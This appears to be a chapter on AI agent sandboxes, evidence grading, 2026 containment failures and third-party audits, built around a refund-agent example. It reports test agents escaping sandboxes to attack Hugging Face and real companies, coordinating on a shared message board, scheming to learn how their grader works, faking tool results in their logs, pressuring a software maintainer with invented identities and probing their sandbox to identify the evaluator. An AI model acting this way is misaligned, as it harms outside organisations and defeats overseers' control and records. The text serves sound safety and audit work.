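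The same sandbox can hide a different failure. When a customer's card has expired, the real payment service replies "pending" and rejects the refund a few hours later. The fake service always replies "paid", so in the sandbox the agent correctly tells every customer that the money is on its way. After release, customers with expired cards wait for money that never arrives. More sandbox trials would not reveal this failure, because the fake service never replies "pending". The double payment for the kettle would also stay hidden if the fake service always answered at once.

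Engineers can look for such differences by comparing the fake service with recorded traffic from the real one. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal apps, did this for 14 simulated tools from the workplace app Lark. It used 50 real interactions, half of them failures, and restored the conditions before each one so that the simulated tool started from the same point. A simpler simulation used for comparison gave generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. The shop's recordings should include failures too, because a fake service that matches the real one on every successful refund may still treat an expired card differently.

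### Keeping the answers out of reach

Isolation protects the test results as well as the outside world. To grade the refund agent, the shop needs a file with the correct decision for each test message. If the agent can open that file, it may get a perfect score by copying the answers. The shop should keep the answers and the grading program outside the virtual machine, and grade each run after the agent has finished.

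*DreamBench-SWE* (Sarthak Singh, 2026) measures whether coding agents use what they learned in earlier sessions, and it depends entirely on this kind of isolation. In a typical task, a reviewer in the first session tells the agent to use a particular marker in future work. The agent passes a later task only if it reproduces the marker exactly. The later instructions don't include the marker, and the agent works in a container without the answers or sample solutions. Agents with no memory of the earlier sessions passed 21 of 180 tasks, while agents with a word-for-word record passed 82. If the marker had been in a file the agents could read, those without a memory could have passed too, and the comparison would have been weak evidence about the use of memory.

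His containers exclude files, but he does not claim that they block the network. Excluding files may be enough for a private marker, but if a test's solutions are on the internet, blocking the network matters just as much.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo treat a false record as seriously as an escape. A sandbox can fail because harm gets out, or because someone or something changes the evidence inside it. An agent that deletes a line from its own log harms nobody during the test, but the organization may release it because that line is missing.

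### From a sandbox result to a claim about customers

After a good trial, the shop's manager wants to claim that the agent is safe to use with real customers. *AI Sandboxes* offers a method for deciding how far a trial supports such a claim. It divides a sandbox into eight components. In the shop, the system under test is the refund agent, and its environment is the copied orders and the fake payment service. The boundary is the virtual machine with its network rules. Testers control a range of inputs and disturbances, such as customer messages and late payments. Monitors record the run, and interventions such as the stop control can end it. The shop keeps artifacts, including the log, the test messages and the agent's exact version and settings. The eighth component is residual risk, or whatever could still go wrong despite the controls.

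The trial directly supports only a statement about what happened in this sandbox. To extend it to real customers, the shop has to make six assumptions:

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could be false in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The environment matches reality in the ways that matter to the claim | The fake service never replies "pending" |
| Coverage | The trials included the important situations | No test customer tried to trick the agent |
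| Observability | The record shows what engineers need to explain a failure | The log leaves out the pages the agent opened |
| Containment | The boundary limited the harm during the trial | A real payment key was in the copied files |
| Transfer | The results carry over to the real setting | The agent handles old orders well but new products badly |
| Governance | Suitable people review the record, and their review affects the decision | The manager has already announced the release date |

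Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence. They define 15 kinds, from the quality of the logs to the realism of the network, and grade each as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. Only the kinds necessary to the claim count, meaning those whose failure would by itself make the argument invalid. The rule is

strength of the claim = lowest grade among the necessary kinds of evidence.

If nobody knows how good some necessary evidence is, the rule treats it as Absent. Suppose the manager's claim is that the agent can safely pay refunds from the shop's real account. Her evidence might look like this:

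| Necessary evidence | What the shop has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A complete log of every step | Strong |
| Reproducibility | Saved messages and settings, but the supplier may change the model | Moderate |
| Attacks and faults | Trials with late payments, but none with hostile customers | Weak |
| Transfer | No systematic comparison with real use, only a few old cases | Weak |
| Containment on the real account | No test of the limits on the real payment account | Absent |

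The claim is therefore unsupported, however good the log is. Another 100,000 trials in the same sandbox would not change the grade. The shop could instead test whether the real account rejects forbidden payments by attempting small refunds to its own staff. If the limits hold, the grade rises to Weak, and it stays there until the shop improves its evidence on both attacks and transfer. Singh and colleagues similarly conclude that high scores on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two well-known sandboxes for tool-using agents, support claims about tasks in the sandbox but provide no evidence that an agent's permissions would hold on real accounts.

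The manager can also make a smaller claim. "This version handled these 1,000 recorded requests within policy" could be Strong, because it doesn't cover the real account. Or she can change the system so that the claim depends less on the agent. If the payment company itself rejects every refund above £100, the claim that no single refund exceeds £100 no longer depends on the agent's judgement. The shop then needs evidence about that limit, including proof that the agent cannot raise it.

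Like the lowest total in Google's ML Test Score, the rule stops a shop from making up for a lack of important evidence with a lot of easy evidence. But the result depends heavily on which kinds of evidence someone lists as necessary. If the manager leaves out containment, her claim rises from Absent to Weak with no new test. Singh and colleagues forbid omitting a kind of evidence to avoid an inconvenient grade, but a shop that grades itself has nobody to enforce this. They also stress that the grade isn't a probability of safety, and that a claim may be false even if all its evidence is Strong. They graded their own examples, and report no new experiments testing whether higher-graded claims prove true more often.

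### Simulators and imitated tools

A simulator imitates part of the world, as a driving simulator imitates roads and traffic. The shop's fake payment service is a simulator, even if it runs on an ordinary office computer with access to everything. It becomes part of a sandbox only when engineers also limit what the agent can reach and record what it does.

Writing a simulator for every tool takes a long time, so some researchers have a language model imitate the tools. If the agent requests a refund, for example, the model writes the reply a payment service might give. ToolEmu, from 2024, used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools in 144 test cases. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report that the imitation took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. When people reviewed the failures ToolEmu had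 found, they confirmed 68.8 per cent as real risks. That percentage doesn't show how many failures the imitation missed.

Models newer than GPT-4 still simulate tools poorly when those tools change records. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received the complete records of a small system, the code of a tool and an agent's request, and had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the records. The researchers compared its answer with the result of running the code. The models got the records right at least 97 per cent of the time when the request should have changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 per cent of the time when it should have changed something.

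Many of the wrong answers looked right to the agent. Liu and colleagues found that, for four of the models, 50 to 64 per cent of the wrong records came with a completely correct reply when the request changed at least three values. In the shop, an imitated payment service might reply that it has refunded £35 but leave the order marked as unpaid. When the customer writes again, the agent finds no refund and pays a second time, and the engineers would blame the agent for a mistake that the imitation caused.

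The scoring was strict, since one wrong value made the whole set of records wrong. Some values, such as the exact time of a change, cannot be predicted without running the code. The main results also come from models with reasoning turned off. Even so, a shop should use imitated tools mainly to search quickly for possible failures, then try to reproduce each one with a coded service before changing the agent.

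### Isolation against fidelity

Each restriction that makes a sandbox safer can also make it less like the shop where the agent will work. If the engineers block internet access, the agent can't check where a parcel is. They can copy the courier's website into the sandbox, but the copy will go out of date. If they allow access to the real website instead, the agent has a way to send information out.

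The right balance depends on what the tester wants to know. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of agents that give orders to other agents, the fake tools always reply as if the request had succeeded. This prevents real harm and is enough to measure whether an agent is willing to take a harmful action, but it can't show whether the action would have worked. The shop can use the same approach to find out whether its agent would try a forbidden refund, but not whether the harness would stop it.

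Some failures take several steps to develop, so a tester will see them only if the sandbox keeps the effects of earlier steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, argue that tests with fixed tool replies miss such cases. They gave agents working stand-ins for email, websites and financial accounts that keep their contents from one step to the next. In the shop, a customer might persuade the agent to save a note that she is always entitled to a refund. A week later, the agent might read the note and refund her for a parcel she never returned. A tester would miss this failure in a sandbox that resets after each conversation.

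Few safety tests are very realistic. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues examined, one used live systems, four ran real tools in containers, 34 used simpler isolated tool environments and one used imitated tools. The researchers report that more realistic tests consistently find more unsafe behaviour, which would mean that a simple sandbox makes agents look safer than they are. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so realism may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order (agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks cover different risks, but the shop can't assume that the model with the best score in one sandbox is also the safest for refunds.

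Strict isolation doesn't make a sandbox anonymous either. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox with very limited network access and asked it to find out why it was there. It identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding new ways to recover the same information. Because it was told to investigate, the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would do so on its own. AISI adds that removing every detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment can itself lead an agent to suspect a test. For the refund agent, realistic but invented clutter is probably better than an empty machine.

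### Staged releases and regulatory sandboxes

No sandbox can reproduce everything about the real shop, so the next step is often a staged release, in which a few users get the system first. The shop might give the agent 1 per cent of its customers and have staff approve every payment. This shows how the real payment service and real customers behave, but a wrong decision can now harm someone. Singh and colleagues' broad definition of a sandbox covers supervised trials in the real world. It is still useful to distinguish these trials from tests with a fake payment service, which can't pay anyone, because staff who approve refunds all day may miss a bad one.

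*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, sets out a gradual path from simulation to real work. Its developers acknowledge that their simulated environments lack the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real ones. They propose first adding uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then moving selected tests to isolated copies of real applications. Only then would the agent do limited, monitored real work, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences. For the shop, the fake service should therefore reply late and reject expired cards before the agent serves any real customers.

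A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and may involve no technical isolation. A company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, and both sides learn how the rules apply to it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs one for financial products, and the European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes in which companies can develop and test AI systems under a public authority's supervision. According to Singh and colleagues, a regulatory sandbox typically produces approvals, a test plan, risk assessments and a final report. These documents show that a supervised process took place, but they don't prove that the system is safe or complies with the law. Singh and colleagues warn that decision-makers may mistake taking part for certification. If the shop joined such a scheme, the authority might approve its plan and supervise the trial, but the engineers would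 still have to build the fake payment service and keep the real keys out.

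## Test environments that failed to contain AI agents in 2026

Developers who keep real credentials out of a sandbox still depend on its boundary to contain the agent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations or people during tests. The tests measured hacking ability, so the testers had told the agents to break into something and had switched off some of the filters that normally block such work. In every case, the testers had misjudged what the agents could reach or what they would do with that access.

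### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Most of the agents involved in the incident used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

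Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet connection. It could install software through a service inside OpenAI's network that fetched packages from the internet. OpenAI assumed that agents would use the service only to get packages. But all the agents shared it, so they could leave messages there for one another, and it had flaws unknown to its maker that gave them a way onto the internet.

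From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they ran their own code on 41 of its workers that process datasets, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to hacking benchmarks.

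Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, five days before OpenAI publicly named its models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert because agents were attacking its research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack. This was nine days after the attack began and 12 days after the agents reached the internet.

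OpenAI blocked ExploitGym that day and removed the package service from the test environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. OpenAI is also extending a system that monitors models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but its engineers already knew what the system had to find.

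### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble in the preceding weeks.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service during training | An internal team saw some of this activity at about that time |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
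| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, on which they had gained administrator access | Rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | Did not discover this until after the attack on Hugging Face |

Monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and people investigated it, but nobody stopped the agents. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance at the time. It concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

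Training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its tools could not do this. It took control of the computer, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI later searched its records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

### METR's investigation

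OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

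Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90 per cent took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

Many of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. Besides distorting the scores, as in the audits of programming tests, the broken tasks gave agents a reason to look for a way out of the test environment.

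Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They did not use this method because they expected the grader to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the grader would have accepted the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions.

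The agents also tried to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in about 7 per cent of the 1,300 or so transcripts, all of them apparently small experiments. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors finally see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, the shop has good reason to keep its log outside the virtual machine.

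OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published text, although the investigators say that a note marks any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

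The investigators needed that access because nobody could read so many long transcripts in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch them lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

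### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden flag. Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, provided the environment. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which Anthropic believed was true.

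Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found six in which models had broken into a total of three real organisations. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

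In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed anything. The registry's security system had removed the harmful package, but nobody had traced it to Anthropic. The company began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and found all three incidents the next day, about three months after the earliest. It has since promised continuous monitoring of test records and stricter checks on outside firms.

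Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. This explains the start of each attack better than what followed. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, where publishing the package would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but cautions that three incidents in different tests are not a controlled comparison.

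The shop could make the same mistake with a domain name. If its engineers invent an email domain for test customers and the domain turns out to exist, the agent may send order details to a stranger. They can avoid this by using a domain that internet authorities reserve for examples and tests, and by blocking outgoing mail.

Anthropic later extended its search and now counts four cases, all in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The outlet had reported over the summer on breaches at three AI labs that shared a vendor. One firm's wrong setting can therefore affect several developers, and each may assume that someone else has checked the network.

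### AISI's 122 runs

AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, by running seven models on them 122 times in total. Virtual machines kept the agents isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and assumed that they would not use it against real people.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took outside the limits of the test across 10 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

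AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The monitoring covered AISI's systems in general and was not designed to watch the test. AISI is now adding live monitoring for its tests, finer control over which addresses agents can contact, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

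CyberScoop reported that a private cybersecurity tester, like AISI, had disclosed that its models had exploited parts of the open internet.

### Who noticed, and how soon

| Tester | Type of cause | How the incident came to light | Time until the tester knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A reachable service | The victim noticed, then live monitoring caught a later attack on OpenAI itself | 9 days from the start of the attack |
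| Anthropic | A misconfigured network and, in one case, a real domain mistaken for a fictional one | Staff read old logs after another company's disclosure | About 3 months for the earliest case |
| AISI | Internet access left on by choice | Live monitoring of general network traffic | 3 days |

Developers cannot rely on victims to detect these incidents. Hugging Face, which has a security team, noticed the hundreds of agents it faced, but two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases noticed nothing. Reading old logs reveals the cases that victims miss, but only after the damage is done and only if someone decides to look. Anthropic searched its logs because of OpenAI's announcement. Other developers may have similar incidents in logs that nobody has searched.

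Live monitoring is faster, but a person or an automatic control has to act on the alert. AISI's staff did so within an hour, whereas OpenAI's staff let the run of 27 June continue. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that an agent escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours because nothing stopped it automatically. The refund agent's automatic stop control is meant to prevent such a delay, and staff can restart the run if the alarm was false.

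### What the rates mean

Two of the testers published enough to calculate a rate.

| Test | Runs with an attack or other unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 23,501 |
| AISI, all models | 10 of 122 | 8 per cent |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21 per cent |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3 per cent |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0 per cent |

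AISI's overall rate is about 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous its agents are, because the two rates cover different kinds of runs. Every agent in AISI's test had internet access. Anthropic picked runs in which a model could have obtained access, and doesn't report how many had an open connection. If only a few hundred did, Anthropic's rate for those runs would be much closer to AISI's.

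The runs were not independent. One of AISI's agents left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent. OpenAI's agents influenced one another on a far larger scale. Formulas that assume independent trials would therefore overstate the precision of these rates.

None of the rates applies to ordinary use, because the agents were told to attack something, the tasks were very hard or impossible, and the testers had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. In preliminary results, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This is the company's own experiment, but such a large drop suggests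 that the set-up matters a great deal. A refund agent has no reason to hack anything on a normal day. It comes closest to facing an impossible task when a customer demands a refund that it has no permitted way to pay, so the shop should include many such requests in its trials.

### Poor engineering or capable agents?

These incidents can be read as ordinary engineering failures. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked whether the test machines were online before testing. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential for a shared service, and its staff let a suspicious run continue. Least privilege, separate credentials and a rehearsed shutdown are old practices that together might have prevented most of the harm.

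Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports other researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's experience in early July is the best evidence for this. Its engineers found the break-in, rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, but the agents were back on the internet within about two days through previously unknown flaws. If California's account of 20 September is right, an agent also got out after two months of hardening.

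Ordinary engineering explains Anthropic's and AISI's cases well, because the connection was open and no agent had to break through anything. It only partly explains OpenAI's case. An engineer can fix every known vulnerability, but she can't test for unknown ones, and hundreds of agents searching together may find them first. She can disconnect the environment completely, which makes the test less realistic. Otherwise, she has to plan for a breach, with several independent barriers and a fast way to stop the run.

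The refund agent is a much weaker threat, but its sandbox also allows a connection to the model supplier's server. The engineers should try to reach other addresses from inside the sandbox before the trial and after every change to the network. They should also give the agent a key that works only on the supplier's server and that they can cancel at once.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The warnings of May and June will probably matter to this argument, and much of the public evidence for them comes from OpenAI's own report.

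According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for every proven violation.

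California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. If the count is accurate, OpenAI has published only a minority of its cases, even though it has disclosed more about its failures than any other company, and outsiders can't tell how the unpublished cases differ from the published ones.

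OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

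## Third-party audits: kinds, access and levels of assurance

Most of the public evidence about the breaches of 2026 comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. They chose what to publish, and outsiders have had little chance to check their accounts against the records. A third-party audit gives an outsider that chance, and it can take place before release, while there is still time to fix what the auditor finds.

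An audit needs criteria, evidence and a conclusion. In the shop, one criterion might be that no version of the refund agent goes live after failing a safety test. The evidence would be the test logs and release records, and the conclusion would be the auditor's judgement of whether the shop followed the rule.

Other kinds of examination lack at least one of these parts. An evaluation measures something, such as how often the agent makes false promises, but someone still needs a criterion to decide whether a rate of, say, 2 per cent is acceptable. In a red-team exercise, testers act like attackers and look for any way to make the system misbehave. Getting a forbidden refund within an hour would show that the shop has a problem, but the shop learns less if the testers fail, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. An auditor can use both methods to collect evidence.

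A certificate is a short statement that a product or company meets a standard, and it doesn't always rest on an outside audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the European Union's CE mark as an example. Manufacturers of many products may declare compliance based on their own tests, and only high-risk products need a review by an accredited outside body. Unlike a certificate, an audit report also explains the auditor's reasoning and lists what she did not examine.

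### Who examines what

In a first-party audit, a company examines itself, often through its internal audit department. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as a shop might examine the company that rents it a model. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither the company itself nor its customer. Brundage and colleagues accept that internal auditors are somewhat independent of the teams that build products, but not enough to convince outsiders. A customer has good reason to look for faults, but mainly for those that affect its own business.

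In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models. The exercise resembled third-party work because neither company had built the models it tested, but it was closer to a pair of evaluations than to an independent audit. Rivals testing each other at the same time might exaggerate each other's faults, or play them down in the hope of similar treatment. Brundage and colleagues call the exchange a promising development and describe it as an assessment, their general term for any evaluation or check of a claim.

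Audits also differ in what they cover. An auditor can examine a model on its own, an application that includes the model's harness and tools, or the organisation that decides when to release them. Brundage and colleagues consider the organisation the most important, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the whole, which they call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might correctly find that the customers' version of the refund agent obeys the £100 limit, but never learn that support staff use another version with no limit. Similarly, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once it has tools. An audit of the model alone can also overstate the risk, since strict controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

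The shop also rents its model, which makes the auditor's job harder. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model has been audited too. If the supplier won't share its records, the auditor has to list the model's training among the things she could not check.

### An audit of the refund agent

Brundage and colleagues designed their auditing process for developers of the most capable models, but its steps also suit the shop. Suppose the shop claims on its website that every version of the agent passes all its safety tests before release, and an auditor agrees to check this.

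She and the shop first agree on the scope, which covers the agent, its harness and the past 40 weeks of release decisions. She keeps the right to widen it, because the most important problem may be just outside it.

Next, they set the criteria before she sees any results. One is the claim on the website. Another comes from the shop's own policy, which forbids a release if the agent makes a false promise of money in any test. She adds some criteria from the law and from good practice elsewhere, because a company judged only against its own promises could do well by promising very little.

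The auditor then asks for access to the staff, the release records, the full test logs, complaints and a copy of the agent in the sandbox. If the shop refused without a good reason, she would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

The shop updates the agent every week, so there are 40 release records. The auditor picks which ones to read, since the shop might offer her the tidiest. If one record contains a breach and she reads ten at random, she has a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If four records contain a breach, her chance of finding at least one is

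1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70 per cent.

These odds are poor and the 40 records are short, so she reads them all. She samples only the customer conversations, which number in the tens of thousands.

Someone ticked "safety tests complete" in the record for a week in late November. The full log for that week shows that in 6 of 300 difficult test conversations, the agent promised money it could not pay. The operations manager wrote "waived, fix after Christmas" below the result, and the version went live the next morning.

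The auditor now runs the shop's tests on the current version, along with new ones that the shop hasn't seen. The agent passes them all because the engineers corrected the fault in January, so an auditor who had only tested the agent would have found nothing wrong. The shop's own tests had detected the failure in November. The mistake was the manager's decision, which left traces only in the log and in people's memories.

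She interviews the engineer and the manager separately. The engineer remembers two other waivers that nobody wrote down. The manager thought that "complete" meant only that someone had run the tests. No written rule covers who may waive a result, so the same thing could happen again next Christmas.

The shop receives a draft and may correct factual errors. After the shop shows that the test oracle wrongly rejected two of the six replies in November, the auditor changes the figure to four. The shop also asks her to leave out the waiver because the fault no longer exists. She refuses but includes the shop's response in the report.

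In her report, the auditor sets out the scope, the level of assurance, her conclusion and reasoning, and her recommendations. She also specifies which version and settings the report covers, and which changes would end its validity. She concludes that the claim on the website was false for at least one version, and recommends that nobody responsible for sales should be able to waive a safety test. The directors receive the full report, and the public may receive a summary that she has confirmed is fair.

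### What each kind of access allows

The auditor found the waiver because she could read internal records. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by how much the auditor can see:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to inputs that she chooses | Run test sets and attack by trial and error |
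| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | See how close the model came to a bad reply and adjust the attack |
| White-box | All of the model's internal numbers and calculations | Compute attacks, study how the model reaches an output and train it further |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace failures to their causes and concentrate on known weaknesses |

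Suppose the auditor wants to know whether any message can make the agent promise a forbidden refund. With queries alone, she can only try one message after another and see whether each works. If she can also see token probabilities, she may notice that a new wording has raised the chance of the promise from one in a million to one in a thousand, and build on that wording. With white-box access, she can use gradients to calculate which small change to the input would raise that chance most. She can also train the model a little further to check for harmful abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed.

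She would not learn from any of this how people at the company make decisions. Brundage and colleagues therefore include interviews, informal conversations and attendance at meetings in the access they list as useful. An interview can reveal where staff depart from a written procedure, as it did with the unrecorded waivers.

### Gender Shades

Outsiders can sometimes learn a great deal from queries alone. In the best-known example, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures from standard tests and did not describe the training data, but the services were open to the public.

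The researchers first needed better test photographs. In two existing sets, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin. They built a new set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. They ran the test in April and May 2017. These are the error rates in per cent:

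| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 100 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

The overall rate depends on who is in the test set. IBM's is the average of its four group rates, weighted by the size of each group:

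0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1 per cent.

In IJB-A, a US government test set, 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 per cent were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's service had kept its error rate for each group, its overall error rate on that set would have been about 5.1 per cent. A company could have reported this figure honestly without anyone noticing that the service failed on one in three darker-skinned women.

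Differences between the parliaments' photographs could not fully account for the gap, although the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by looking separately at South Africa, where the portraits were of good quality and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women.

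The researchers suspected that the cause was too few similar faces in the training data, but they could not inspect the data to confirm this. Microsoft and Face++ also returned labels without scores, so the researchers could not test whether a different cut-off would have treated the groups more equally.

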